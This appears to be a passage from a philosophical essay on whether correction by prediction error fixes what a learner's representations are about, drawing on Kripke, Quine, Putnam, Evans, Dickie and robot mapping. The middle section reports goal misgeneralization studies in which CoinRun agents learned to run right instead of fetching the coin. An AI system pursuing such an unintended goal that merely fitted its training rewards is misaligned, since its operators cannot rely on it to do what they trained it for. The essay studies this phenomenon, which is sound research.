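| Facchin, if the map is a generative network | Nothing | Nothing |

In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Hohwy argues that a creature whose inputs are all faked by a demon would still be right about the causal structure of its surroundings and ignorant only of what they are made of. He takes the content of "arm" to be a role, roughly that of something that tends to rise when friends are near and interacts in certain ways with tiredness and heavy objects. The demon's machinery must contain something that plays this role, because the demon has to respond to the creature's actions. Hohwy notes the similarity to David Chalmers's discussion of worlds like the one in *The Matrix*.

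This view faces a problem if the simulator, instead of storing positions, contains a table with a reading for every possible sequence of commands. The software would receive the same inputs, but nothing in the table would play the role of the post. On Kiefer and Hohwy's external measure, the software would misrepresent the causes of its inputs without any prediction error. Kiefer and Hohwy could fairly answer that such a table is impossible in practice, because with ten possible commands, twenty steps would take more than 10²⁰ rows.

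Dretske's argument and Burge's theory both tie the content of a system's states to the surroundings in which those states formed, though Burge developed his theory for animals, not robots. The second robot's states formed in surroundings that contained posts, so its entry is about a post and is now false. Buckner's definition refers to the present environment, so the content of the robot's states would change soon after the switch, as the fox's did on the island.

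If the two robots happen to have the same map, then from then on they receive the same inputs and make the same revisions in the same surroundings. On Dretske's and Burge's views, however, only one of them has an entry about a post. Such a pair would refute the claim that revision is sufficient, unless "matching surroundings" includes the places where the robots learned.

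## Rival contents that fit the same corrections

Suppose the robot learned in a real warehouse and its map entry is about something in the aisle, as step 4 requires. The entry might still be about the post, the front half of the post, or anything that is either a post or a steel upright, since each of these could fit every correction the robot has made. According to step 5, it is about only one of them.

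Content is *indeterminate* when the candidates differ and no fact makes one of them the content, so looking harder can't settle which it is. This is different from ignorance. A manager who has never opened the map doesn't know whether entry 12 is for a post or a fire extinguisher, but she can look. Indeterminacy is also different from vagueness, since each candidate may be perfectly precise. If the map labels some aisles "narrow", an aisle 1.9 m wide may be a borderline case, even though the label has only one content.

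It is often unclear whether the content is indeterminate or we just don't know what it is. Shea mentions a dispute over whether mirror neurons represent other agents' goals or only their patterns of action. He says theorists in such disputes may agree about everything an animal responds to and does. He thinks they lack a well-founded theory of content, which would mean the problem is ignorance. Someone who thinks there are no facts beyond responses and behaviour will say that the content is indeterminate.

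*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a distinction from research on inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Sometimes two goals fit the behaviour so far, but a new situation would separate them. In other cases no situation would, for example when one goal doubles all the rewards of the other. Similarly, some rival contents that fit the same corrections could be separated by a correction in a new situation, while others would fit every possible correction equally well.

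### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so every reward fitted "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall" equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

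The researchers then made the end wall permeable. Every time an agent reached the wall, it went through (n = 114), which fits "go right" but not "reach the wall". The agents also had a *critic*, a component that predicts future reward and helps train the part that acts. The critic's predictions were highest at the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. So the critic and the part that acts learned to respond to different things, although they were trained on the same rewards.

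An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often this happens on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that just moved and jumped rightwards got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and a trained agent got it in 59.13%. The researchers' proprietary algorithm then compared images from 50 new levels, without any rewards, with images from training. This was enough to produce two candidate goals, roughly "coin" and "right-hand end", but a person had to choose between them. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels, and the figure rose to 71.70% after a person picked the correct candidate.

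Further training can also select between rival contents. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

But the levels that separate two goals can be too rare to affect which goal the agent learns. Suppose that getting the coin earns 1 point, that 3% of levels separate "coin" from "right", and that training stops when the agent's average score is within 0.05 of the best possible. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.03, so training may stop there. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. In two of their three maze environments, standard training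 produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. They got better results with an adversary that keeps choosing levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This works only if the adversary can find or create such levels, and if the reward is correct in them.

If the content of the critic's state depends on what the agent could already tell apart, then before the coin moved the state was about the wall. If it depends on where correction would lead, the answer varies with the levels that come next. The state was about the coin if some later levels place the coin at random. But if the coin will always lie by the wall, correction never separates the coin from the wall, and Buckner's theory doesn't determine which one the state was about, as with the fox on the pond that had only ducks.

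### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a rival of the same kind that is harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5.

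1. All her past answers fit both plus and quus.
2. Any rule she remembers giving herself, such as "count the two heaps together", is made of more words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too.
3. Her dispositions don't settle the matter. They are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, and they include dispositions to make mistakes.
4. Nothing else about her settles it either.
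5. So there is no fact that she meant plus.

Kripke rejects the reply that a person would give the correct sum for any two numbers if she had a larger brain and lived long enough. He answers that we have no idea what such a person would say, and that she might go mad. We could stipulate that the larger brain would let her carry out her intention to add, but the sceptic is asking whether she has that intention.

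A learner that deals with physical things has an advantage over Kripke's adder because observation can correct it. Suppose the robot learns to estimate the total weight of two crates and checks its estimates with a floor scale. If every crate so far has weighed less than 57 kg, its estimates fit both "sum" and "quus". When crates of 68 kg and 57 kg arrive, the scale reads 125 kg. A robot that expected 5 kg will revise its model, so further observation answers this version of the sceptic.

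Now suppose the scale can't show more than 300 kg. If the robot puts two crates of 170 kg on it, the scale reads 300, and correction will teach the robot to expect 300 for anything heavier. If the content of the robot's state is whatever correction would eventually teach it to expect, the state was about weight only up to 300 kg and about the figure 300 beyond that, so an estimate of 340 kg would be a mistake. We would rather say that the scale is wrong. To get that result, we could ask what correction would teach the robot to expect with a better scale. But, as with the fox that stopped approaching ducks, we could justify that choice only by assuming what the state is about, which is Kripke's objection to ideal dispositions.

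A second way of detecting weight would help, as it did with the charging post. The robot's motors draw more current for heavier loads, so they could reveal the scale's fault above 300 kg. But the motors will also stall at some weight, and any further method of detection would likewise raise the limit without removing it. A defender might do better to accept the limit and say that the robot's state is about weight within the range where something could correct it, and that there is no fact about its content beyond that range. Step 5 would then hold only within that range, which may be enough for a warehouse robot.

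### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) describes a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Quine argues that the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and that no evidence could decide between them:

1. What a word means depends only on what speakers are disposed to say and do in observable circumstances.
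2. A rabbit is present whenever undetached rabbit parts are, and the reverse, so showing people rabbits can't separate the two meanings.
3. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would separate them only if the linguist already knew which word meant "same". She could translate that word as "part of the same animal as" and keep "rabbit part".
4. So both translations fit all the dispositions, and there is no further fact for either to get right.

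The robot has no language, but the same question arises for its entry. If the robot never counts posts, the entry could be about the post or about its undetached front half. If it does count, and expects two free plugs in a bay with two posts, that seems to favour whole posts, since each post has many parts. But one can also reinterpret the counting as counting the wholes to which the parts belong.

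The philosopher Gareth Evans replied to Quine that we should look at how words combine. If people say "white gavagai" only when the whole animal is white, and not when a brown rabbit has one white foot, the natural explanation is that "gavagai" applies to animals. A follower of Quine can still translate "white" as "part of a white animal". Further observation can't rule this out, because each such change to the translation leaves every prediction the same. Her account explains the speakers' behaviour less well, but whether that matters depends on premise 1, which leaves out everything inside the speaker. If a robot stored posts and their parts in separate entries and used the entries differently, that would be a reason to treat one entry as being about the whole post.

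### Three objects and six readings

Hilary Putnam published the mathematical version of this argument in the early 1980s, and it applies to any system of labels. For example, a warehouse might contain only a post, a shelf and a door. A map of it has three names, a mark H for things that hum, and a relation L for "stands immediately left of".

| On the map | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
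| a | The post | The shelf |
| b | The shelf | The door |
| c | The door | The post |
| H applies to | The post | The shelf |
| L holds between | Post and shelf; shelf and door | Shelf and door; door and post |

On the usual reading, "a is H" is true because the post hums. On the shifted reading, a names the shelf and H applies to it, so the sentence is still true. "b is H" is false on both readings, and "a is L to b" is true on both. The shift replaces objects consistently in both the names and the predicates, so it can't change whether any statement is true. Three objects allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 readings, including the usual one, and ten allow 3,628,800.

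Further observation can't separate these readings, even in principle. On the shifted reading, H means something like "is the shelf, at a time when the post is humming", so if the post stops humming, H stops applying to the shelf. Putnam holds that observation can at most settle which statements are true, and that a shift like this preserves the truth of all of them. It follows that observation never settles what the names refer to. We might add a theory that names refer to what causes us to use them, but Putnam replies that this only adds more statements, which we can reinterpret in the same way.

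David Lewis and others thought this reply missed the point. A causal theory of reference requires that the post actually causes changes in a, not just that a sentence about causing comes out true. The robot meets this requirement, since moving the post changes the sensor reading and leads the robot to revise a, whereas repainting the shelf has no effect on a. Correction is a causal process and does more than settle which statements are true. Step 5 therefore survives this argument if causation helps to fix content, but causation also connects the entry to the echo, the cable and the steel upright.

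### Structure without relations

Max Newman made a related point in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. If a model represents the world merely by sharing its structure, it is right when some relation among things outside has the same pattern as the relations inside it. But there is always such a relation if there are enough things. The pattern of L on the map is a chain of three. A mop, a spider and the manager's hat also form a chain if we pair the mop with the spider and the spider with the hat. So the claim that the warehouse has the map's structure amounts to little more than the claim that it contains at least three things, and observation could refute it only by showing that there are fewer.

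The sensors tie some parts of the robot's map to particular inputs, so the map has more than structure, and any rival reading has to preserve those ties. Newman's objection still applies to whatever the map is taken to represent behind the inputs. The natural reply, that distance is a real relation and the pairing of a mop with a spider is not, requires an account of which relations are real.

### The same predictions from different hidden causes

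Learning theory has its own version of these arguments, and here one can check the rival by calculation. Suppose a robot monitors two readings as it carries a load, the current in its motor, x₁, and the vibration of its frame, x₂. Both depend on two hidden variables, the heaviness of the load, h, and the roughness of the floor, r. Each is a deviation from its average, in units that give it a variance of 1. The two vary independently, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The robot's model is:

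x₁ = 3h + r

x₂ = h + 3r

A rotation by 45 degrees turns h and r into two new variables:

u = (h + r)/√2

v = (r − h)/√2

So u is high when the load is heavy and the floor is rough, and v is high when the floor is rough and the load is light. Each has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of r and h, which is 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v have exactly the same distribution as h and r. A second robot could therefore use this model:

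x₁ = (4u − 2v)/√2

x₂ = (4u + 2v)/√2

Both models give each reading a variance of 10 and the pair a covariance of 6. Means, variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the models give the same probability to every possible pair of readings. The two robots therefore make the same predictions and the same errors whatever happens, even though one has a state for the load and a state for the floor and the other has neither.

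Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, not only those that follow bell curves. Infinitely many ways of mixing the variables make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the distribution unchanged, so a learner that receives only observations can't tell which variables produced them. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods. Random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without labels they could not pick out the models that had separated the variables well.

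Extra assumptions can restore a unique answer. If the hidden variables combine in simple sums, as in the robot's model, and are independent but not Gaussian, a learner can recover them, except for their order and scale. Suppose, for example, that h and r are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then u is √2 only when both are 1, and v is then 0. So u and v are no longer independent, and a learner that looks for independent causes will reject them. Locatello and colleagues also mention methods that use labels, or known relations between samples such as the frames of a video.

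Even when the robots can act on the world, we still need an assumption to choose between their models. If the first robot puts down its load, h falls and r stays the same. The second robot can predict the same readings by changing both u and v. We prefer the first model because we assume that putting something down changes one cause, not two.

A defender of step 5 can point out that the two robots have different inner states. The second robot's u-state varies with a combination of load and floor, so perhaps it represents that combination, and each robot's content is determinate. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how each robot computes its estimates as well as on the errors it receives. If two systems count as revising alike whenever they receive the same errors, the robots are a counterexample to the claim that revision is enough for determinate content.

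### What a capable agent must contain

Other theorems seem more encouraging. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks, an outsider can recover a model of the agent's surroundings from its choices alone.

Suppose that a door opens with some unknown probability when the robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times and offer it two ways to succeed. If its first move is to the left, the door must open at most k times. If its first move is to the right, the door must open more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier outcome. We repeat the question for every k, and if the robot switches from right to left at about k = 70, we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. For a true probability P, the error in an estimate of this kind is at most:

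√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the greatest number of subgoals the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001.

The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent observes it completely and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to partially observed environments and to agents that choose partly at random, provided in the latter case that δ is below one half. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions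 need not have such a model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a similar result about causes. An agent that keeps making near-optimal decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They assume that we know what the agent is trying to achieve, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't alter the variables that affect its success. Even then, the result has exceptions in some finely tuned environments.

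All of this is consistent with the impossibility result, because the theorems start from a fixed list of states or variables. To question the robot about the door, we had to describe the open door in our own terms. If we shifted all those terms, as on Putnam's map, the same choices would give us the same probabilities under different labels. The causal theorem considers changes to one variable at a time, but changing only the load changes one variable if we use h and r, and two if we use u and v. Richens and colleagues make no claims about what the agent knows. They also point out that the probabilities they recover usually fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". The theorems are good evidence that capable agents carry a lot of information about their surroundings, but step 5 also has to explain why the information is about those variables and not a mixture of them.

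### Are simpler contents favoured?

Quus, the shifted map and the chain from mop to hat all seem artificial. In the 1980s Lewis argued that this is why we don't mean such things. Some properties, such as electric charge, are more *natural* than others, in the sense that things that share them really resemble each other. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation of a thinker is the one that does best overall at fitting her behaviour and assigning natural contents to her thoughts.

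Appealing to naturalness could exclude rivals that no observation excludes. It is also compatible with the claim that revision suffices, because naturalness is the same for every learner and so isn't an extra condition that a learner must meet. But it often seems to favour the wrong content. Lewis measured a property's naturalness by how simply one could define it in terms of the basic properties of physics. By that measure, "small dark moving speck" is probably more natural than "prey", and a pattern of echoes is probably more natural than "charging post".

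Kripke considered the related suggestion that plus is a simpler hypothesis than quus. He replied that we can use simplicity to choose between hypotheses about some fact, but not to determine what the fact is. Lewis avoids this objection by making naturalness part of what fixes content, not just evidence about it. He then needs a reason why content should depend on naturalness, other than that it gives the answers we want.

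A more modest version of the idea is that learners themselves favour simpler properties. In the CoinRun case, the rewards fitted getting the coin and going right equally well, but something led the agents to go right. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it favoured colour over shape.

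Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though no reward in training had depended on such choices. A single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent preferred in 89.73% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and goals from early training often persisted. Reversing the order of two training stages could change an agent's preferences significantly.

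If many different systems converged on the same distinctions, that might suggest the distinctions belong to the world and not to the learners. Landau and Keren discuss one such claim, the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that as AI models grow, they come to agree on which inputs are similar because they approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that a shared pattern of similarities doesn't fix what either model represents, much as Newman objected to Russell. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that chance matches become more common in larger models. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported agreements disappeared, though some local ones remained.

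So learners favour some properties over others, but which ones seems to depend on their design, their task and the order of their training. Where two contents would lead to different behaviour, as with the coin and the right-hand end, this preference can determine what a learner does before any further correction. But it can't settle whether a learner represents a rabbit or its undetached parts, because the learner would behave exactly the same whichever it favoured.

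## Reference to one particular object

Suppose the robot's map entry is about a whole post, not its front half or its echo. The warehouse has several posts of the same make. According to step 6 of the six-step argument, the entry is about one particular post and not its duplicates.

A state can track a kind of thing perfectly without being about any particular member of that kind. A fox might have a state that is active exactly when a duck is present. If someone replaced every duck on the pond, the state would work as well as before, because it was never about those particular ducks. Singular reference, by contrast, is reference to one particular object. In an example from Openshaw's *Singular Representation* (2018), Alice looks at Leonard the cat and thinks that he is hungry. She can also think about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was, and this thought would still make sense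 if no cat had ever been born at sea. Her thought about Leonard depends on Leonard, and it is false if he has just eaten, however hungry other cats are.

Suppose a technician replaces post A overnight with an identical post in the same spot. The robot's entry is still true if it means "a post stands 4.0 m ahead", but false if it is about A, because A is no longer there. The robot docks as usual and has nothing to correct, so its corrections are compatible with both readings.

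### A duplicate of everything nearby

P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that no description in purely general terms, however long, guarantees reference to one thing. You may know that only one house in your part of the universe has a green door, a cracked step and a pear tree. But a distant region might contain a perfect copy of everything around you, and then two houses would fit the description. It would be strange if your ability to think about your own house depended on whether such a region exists. Strawson answered that the description must include a demonstrative element, such as "here" in "the only such house around here".

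Openshaw draws a weaker conclusion. He agrees that the truth of our thoughts must depend on how things are here and not in the copy, but he argues that a system could meet this condition without referring to any particular thing. Similarly, the truth of "It is raining" depends on the weather where the speaker is, though the sentence doesn't mention a place. The robot's map records every distance from the robot itself, so it concerns this warehouse even if each entry means only that some post stands at a certain distance.

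Two robots in the two regions would make the same revisions forever. If their entries refer to particular posts at all, they refer to different ones. So even a complete record of errors and changes doesn't determine which post an entry is about. A defender of step 6 can fairly reply that the record leaves out what caused the changes, and that each robot's own post caused them. A University of Washington handout on theories of names gives the same argument about a man in love. Someone he has never met may fit his whole description of his beloved, but he loves the person he has met. On this reply, causal contact selects the post, so a defender still has to explain what correction contributes.

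### Knowing which steel ball

Gareth Evans thought that contact with an object was not enough to make thought about it possible. In one of his cases, a man sees a steel ball spinning at the end of a cord. A blow to the head wipes out the memory, and the next day he sees a second ball that looks exactly the same. Later he remembers seeing one ball, and this memory comes entirely from the second day. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans concludes that the man can't think about the second ball, although it seems to him that he can, and most people would agree with him. If someone showed the man both balls, he could do nothing to establish which one he meant.

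Evans bases this verdict on a requirement he took from Bertrand Russell, that a thinker must know which object her thought is about. According to Sainsbury's *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (2025), Evans explains this knowledge as an ability to distinguish the object from all other things, by perceiving it, recognising it or knowing facts true of it alone. The basic difference between a physical thing and all others is what sort of thing it is and where it is at a given time. The thinker need not already know the location. Openshaw mentions a person who notices a beetle eating away inside a beam and can think about that beetle because she is in a position to track it down.

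Many philosophers find the requirement too strict. In his London Review of Books review of *The Varieties of Reference* (1983), Hilary Putnam objected that, under this requirement, someone who remembers an eagle flying past very fast, but not which direction he was looking, could not think about that eagle. John McDowell, who edited the book after Evans's death, replied that Putnam had applied Evans's account of present perception to a case of memory. Sainsbury's objection is harder to answer. Students who hear a lecturer say that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist can use the name to refer to Hume. Evans accepts this but has to say that some of them still can't think about Hume. Sainsbury rejects that distinction because he thinks intending to refer to someone is already a way of thinking about him. *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing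 Sight of Objects* (2017), which defends Evans, concedes that his view has few followers and argues that he never meant the requirement to fix reference.

If Evans is right, a robot that tracks its own position can refer to post A, because it can tell A from B by where they stand. A robot that recognises posts only by their shape can't, even if it refines its model of that shape every day. Both robots revise their models, but only the first can locate the posts, and revision helps only when it improves that ability.

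### Beliefs that converge on an object

Imogen Dickie's principle requires less than Evans's. As Heck's *Cognitive Hunger* reports it, a set of beliefs is about an object if and only if the way the thinker justifies them *converges* on that object, meaning that the beliefs would fail to match the object only through bad luck, and that any match is not merely good luck.

Suppose you are watching a grapefruit roll along a table and form the belief "that is round". Dickie (2017), in *Reference and Justification*, argues for one half of the principle like this:

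1. Your belief is about the grapefruit.
2. A belief that something is round is true if and only if the thing it is about is round.
3. So your belief is true if and only if the grapefruit is round.
4. If your belief is justified, you will be unlucky if it is not true.
5. So if it is justified, you will be unlucky if the grapefruit is not round.

This argument goes from aboutness to convergence. Step 6 needs the converse, from convergence to aboutness, and Dickie gives a longer argument for that in *Fixing Reference* (2015).

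In Dickie's theory, each set of beliefs has a privileged source that overrides the others. If you are looking at a grapefruit and somebody tells you it is square, you go by what you see. With names, the justification comes from other people's reports, as the review of *Fixing Reference* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. So the source that a thinker allows to correct the others helps determine what her beliefs are about. Heck doubts that many kinds of belief have a single overriding source, but thinks Dickie may not need one.

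Some or all of this may not apply to a robot, which may have no beliefs to justify. Heck suggests that justification here could just mean how a belief was formed and what maintains it. Dickie also requires this way of forming beliefs to be rational, which brings in norms. She explains its rationality by a need to represent things outside the mind, which people feel much as they feel hunger. Heck objects that this need seems too luxurious for most people who have ever lived, let alone for animals, and suspects that it grows out of more basic needs, such as finding food and getting home, which an animal meets with a map of its surroundings. A robot looking for its charger is in much the same position as that animal.

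Another difficulty is what counts as the same way of forming a belief. Dickie says that your belief comes from a causal interaction with your own surroundings, so a duplicate grapefruit in another galaxy makes no difference to it. Openshaw replies that other parts of her theory commit her to treating two ways of forming beliefs as the same if the thinker can't tell them apart. Her theory then gives no reason to say that the belief is about your grapefruit rather than the duplicate. He prefers to distinguish ways of forming beliefs by their actual causal routes. On his view, a thought is about an object only if beliefs the thinker formed by that route could not easily have been false of it. A defender of step 6 can adopt this version without accepting Dickie's account of rationality. The entry is then about A only if the robot reliably sends readings of A, and not of other posts, to that entry.

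### Sorting the readings

Roboticists call this sorting *data association*. A simple mapping program handles each reading as follows:

1. From its estimate of its own position, it predicts what the sensor would read for each object on the map.
2. It measures how far the reading is from each prediction, in standard deviations.
3. It rules out objects whose predictions are too far off and gives the reading to the closest of the rest.
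4. If no object is left, it adds a new entry.

The program revises an entry only after matching the reading to an object. Suppose posts stand 4.0 m and 7.0 m ahead in the same aisle, and the sensor reads 4.6 m. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the reading is 1.2 standard deviations from the nearer post and 4.8 from the farther one. With a cut-off of 2, the program assigns it to the nearer post. But if wheel slip has made the robot so unsure of its position that the standard deviation is 2 m, the distances shrink to 0.3 and 1.2 standard deviations, and the reading could have come from either post.

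Now suppose that A and B are identical posts in different aisles and the robot is unsure which aisle it is in. Its recent movements make the probability 0.7 that it faces A and 0.3 that it faces B. It then picks up a faint second echo, from a wall behind the post. Because the walls are at different distances, this echo has a probability of 0.2 if the robot faces A and 0.6 if it faces B. By Bayes's rule:

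P(A, given the echo) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

That leaves about 0.56 for B, so a single echo has made B the more probable of the two. The wall caused this change, since an echo from the post itself would have been equally likely in both aisles and would have left the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3.

The robot could now use the reading to revise its entry for B. By its own estimate, it would have a 44% chance of revising the wrong entry, so any gain in accuracy about B would depend a good deal on luck. More cautious programs divide the revision between the two entries, or keep both possibilities open until further readings favour one.

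However, the robot can revise the *wrong* entry only if each entry is already about a particular post. The calculation presupposes this. It gives the probability that the robot is facing A, but doesn't explain what makes one of the robot's hypotheses a hypothesis about A. Swapping the two posts throughout, as on Putnam's shifted map, would leave every number the same.

### Three observations of A and twelve of B

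Suppose the robot measures A three times and gets 4.0 m each time. Staff then switch it off, carry it to the matching aisle and switch it on again. (Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem.) B stands 4.6 m from the place where they put it down. The robot treats the difference as an error in its map and measures B twelve times, adding each reading to the same entry. If the entry is a simple average, it ends up at:

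(3 × 4.0 + 12 × 4.6) / 15 = 4.48 m

| What fixes the object | After 3 observations of A | After 12 more, of B |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A, and the entry is correct | A, and it is 0.48 m out |
| Dominant source | A, and the entry is correct | B, and it is 0.12 m out |
| Future convergence, if the move was predictable | B, and the entry is 0.60 m out | B, and it is 0.12 m out |
| Future convergence, if the move was a fluke | A, and the entry is correct | B, and it is 0.12 m out |

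If the object that first gave rise to an entry fixes what the entry is about, the robot's twelve observations have made an accurate entry worse. Saul Kripke similarly traces a name back through a chain of speakers to an original naming. But a name can come to refer to something else without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding, usually blamed on Marco Polo. Maps that use the name for the island are now considered correct.

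Evans used this example in 1973 to argue that we should look instead at the *dominant source* of the information that goes with a name. Openshaw discusses a related case of Evans's, in which you get to know a man slightly and his identical twin then takes his place. At first your beliefs are still mainly about the original man. Later, neither man is the dominant source for a while, and eventually the twin becomes dominant.

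For the robot, the length of this in-between period depends on how it revises. With a simple average, A and B have contributed equally after three observations of B, and B dominates from the fourth. If the robot moves its entry halfway towards each new reading, A's share falls to a half after one observation of B, a quarter after two and 1/4096 after twelve. Two robots that received the same readings could therefore have entries about different posts. It would be odd if what a robot referred to on a particular morning depended on whether an engineer had set the fraction it moves by to 0.5 or 0.1. This doesn't refute the idea of a dominant source, though, and it gives correction some influence over which object an entry is about.

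Being the source of all the information behind a set of beliefs doesn't always make something the object of those beliefs either. Heck recounts Dickie's example of "Geraint the Blue Bard", a name introduced for whoever wrote certain Welsh songs thought to be medieval. Historians studied Geraint for years before they found that Edward Williams had forged the songs. Everything they believed about Geraint came from Williams's work, yet they didn't conclude that Geraint was Williams.

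On a natural extension of Buckner's theory to individuals, the entry is about whichever post further revision would make it fit better. If staff always move the robot to B after its third reading, the entry was about B from the beginning, and the robot's first, perfectly accurate measurement of A was a mistake. This is hard to accept, because the robot was standing in front of A and had never been near B. Treating the move as a fluke avoids this result, but then what the entry is about depends on how staff usually behave. Future correction therefore seems a poor guide to which particular thing a state is about, though it may be a reasonable guide to the kind of thing.

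### Following individuals

People can follow one thing among others that look exactly like it. In experiments reported in Pylyshyn and Storm's *Tracking multiple independent targets* (1988), people watched ten identical objects, up to five of which the experimenters had marked as targets. The marks then disappeared and all ten objects moved at random. People could still distinguish a change in a target from a change in another object, although the targets differed from the other objects only in having been marked earlier.

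Attention might visit the targets one after another and update a remembered position for each. In a second study, Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which this method would be right no more than about 40% of the time, even on conservative assumptions. People were right 87% of the time. Other researchers have since argued that attention might switch quickly enough to explain the result. In *Some Primitive Mechanisms of Spatial Attention*, Pylyshyn proposes instead that vision has a small number of indexes, which stay attached to moving things as a finger might. On his view, an index picks out a thing before the visual system has registered what the thing is like.

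Experiments by Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) suggest that vision also keeps a temporary record of each object, which they called an *object file*. They briefly showed letters inside two shapes, removed the letters and moved the shapes. When a letter reappeared, people named it slightly faster if it was in the shape that had held it before. If this is right, vision updates its record of an object by following the object rather than by matching descriptions. But people can track several objects without keeping them all apart. In later experiments, Pylyshyn gave each target a number at the start and found that people who could still pick out the targets at the end were poor at saying which was which.

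Xu and Carey (1996) studied how infants decide how many objects there are. In one experiment, a toy came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a very different toy did the same on the other side. When the screen was lifted, there were either two toys or one. An infant who had concluded there were two should look longer at the single toy, because it is surprising. After adjusting for infants' general preference for looking at two things, Xu and Carey found that ten-month-olds didn't do this, although they seemed to notice that the toys looked different. They succeeded if they had first seen both toys at once, and twelve-month-olds succeeded without that help. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) found that younger infants could use differences in appearance in a simpler task, so the age at which the ability emerges is in dispute.

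The experiment also shows that a mismatch can lead to different revisions. When a duck goes behind a screen and a truck comes out, a learner can change its existing record or start one for a second object. The prediction error alone doesn't determine which change is correct. That depends on how many objects there are, which the ten-month-olds seem to have judged mainly by where and when things appeared.

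Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested 110 infants aged eleven months to see whether surprise helps them learn. In one experiment, a ball rolled behind a screen towards a wall. When the experimenters removed the screen, the ball either rested against the wall or seemed to have passed through it. They then taught the infants that the ball made a certain sound. Infants who had seen the impossible event learned the connection, while those who had seen the ordinary event showed no sign of learning it. An impossible event did not help infants learn about a new toy that was not part of it. Infants also tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float.

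So the violated expectation affected what infants learned about the object involved. This is some evidence that infants revise beliefs about individual objects, but the test compared the ball with a different-looking toy, so it couldn't show whether infants had learned about that ball or about balls that looked like it. To find out, one could offer them two identical balls, only one of which they had seen pass through the wall.

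### Does correction create the link?

The ball's behaviour was impossible only if the ball beyond the wall was the one that had rolled behind the screen. If it was a second ball of the same make, nothing strange had happened. The robot's readings of 4.0 m and 4.6 m likewise conflict only if they come from the same post. An infant or a robot therefore has to treat two observations as belonging to the same object before one can correct the other. This suggests that correction presupposes a link to an object and can't create it.

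Dickie faces a related charge of circularity. She explains aboutness by justification, justification by truth, and truth by aboutness. In *A virtuous circle*, she argues that the circle is harmless, and she never aimed to reduce any of the three notions to the others. The six-step argument can't use this defence, because it is supposed to start from correction and arrive at aboutness.

A defender might say that the program can treat two readings as readings of one post without referring to that post. The program puts both numbers in the same entry, and if one post keeps supplying those numbers, the entry comes to be about that post. This is a plausible account of how the link begins, and it isn't circular. But it explains the link mostly by the steady supply of readings rather than by revision. A robot that stored its readings of A in one place and never compared them with any prediction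 would have the same causal link to A.

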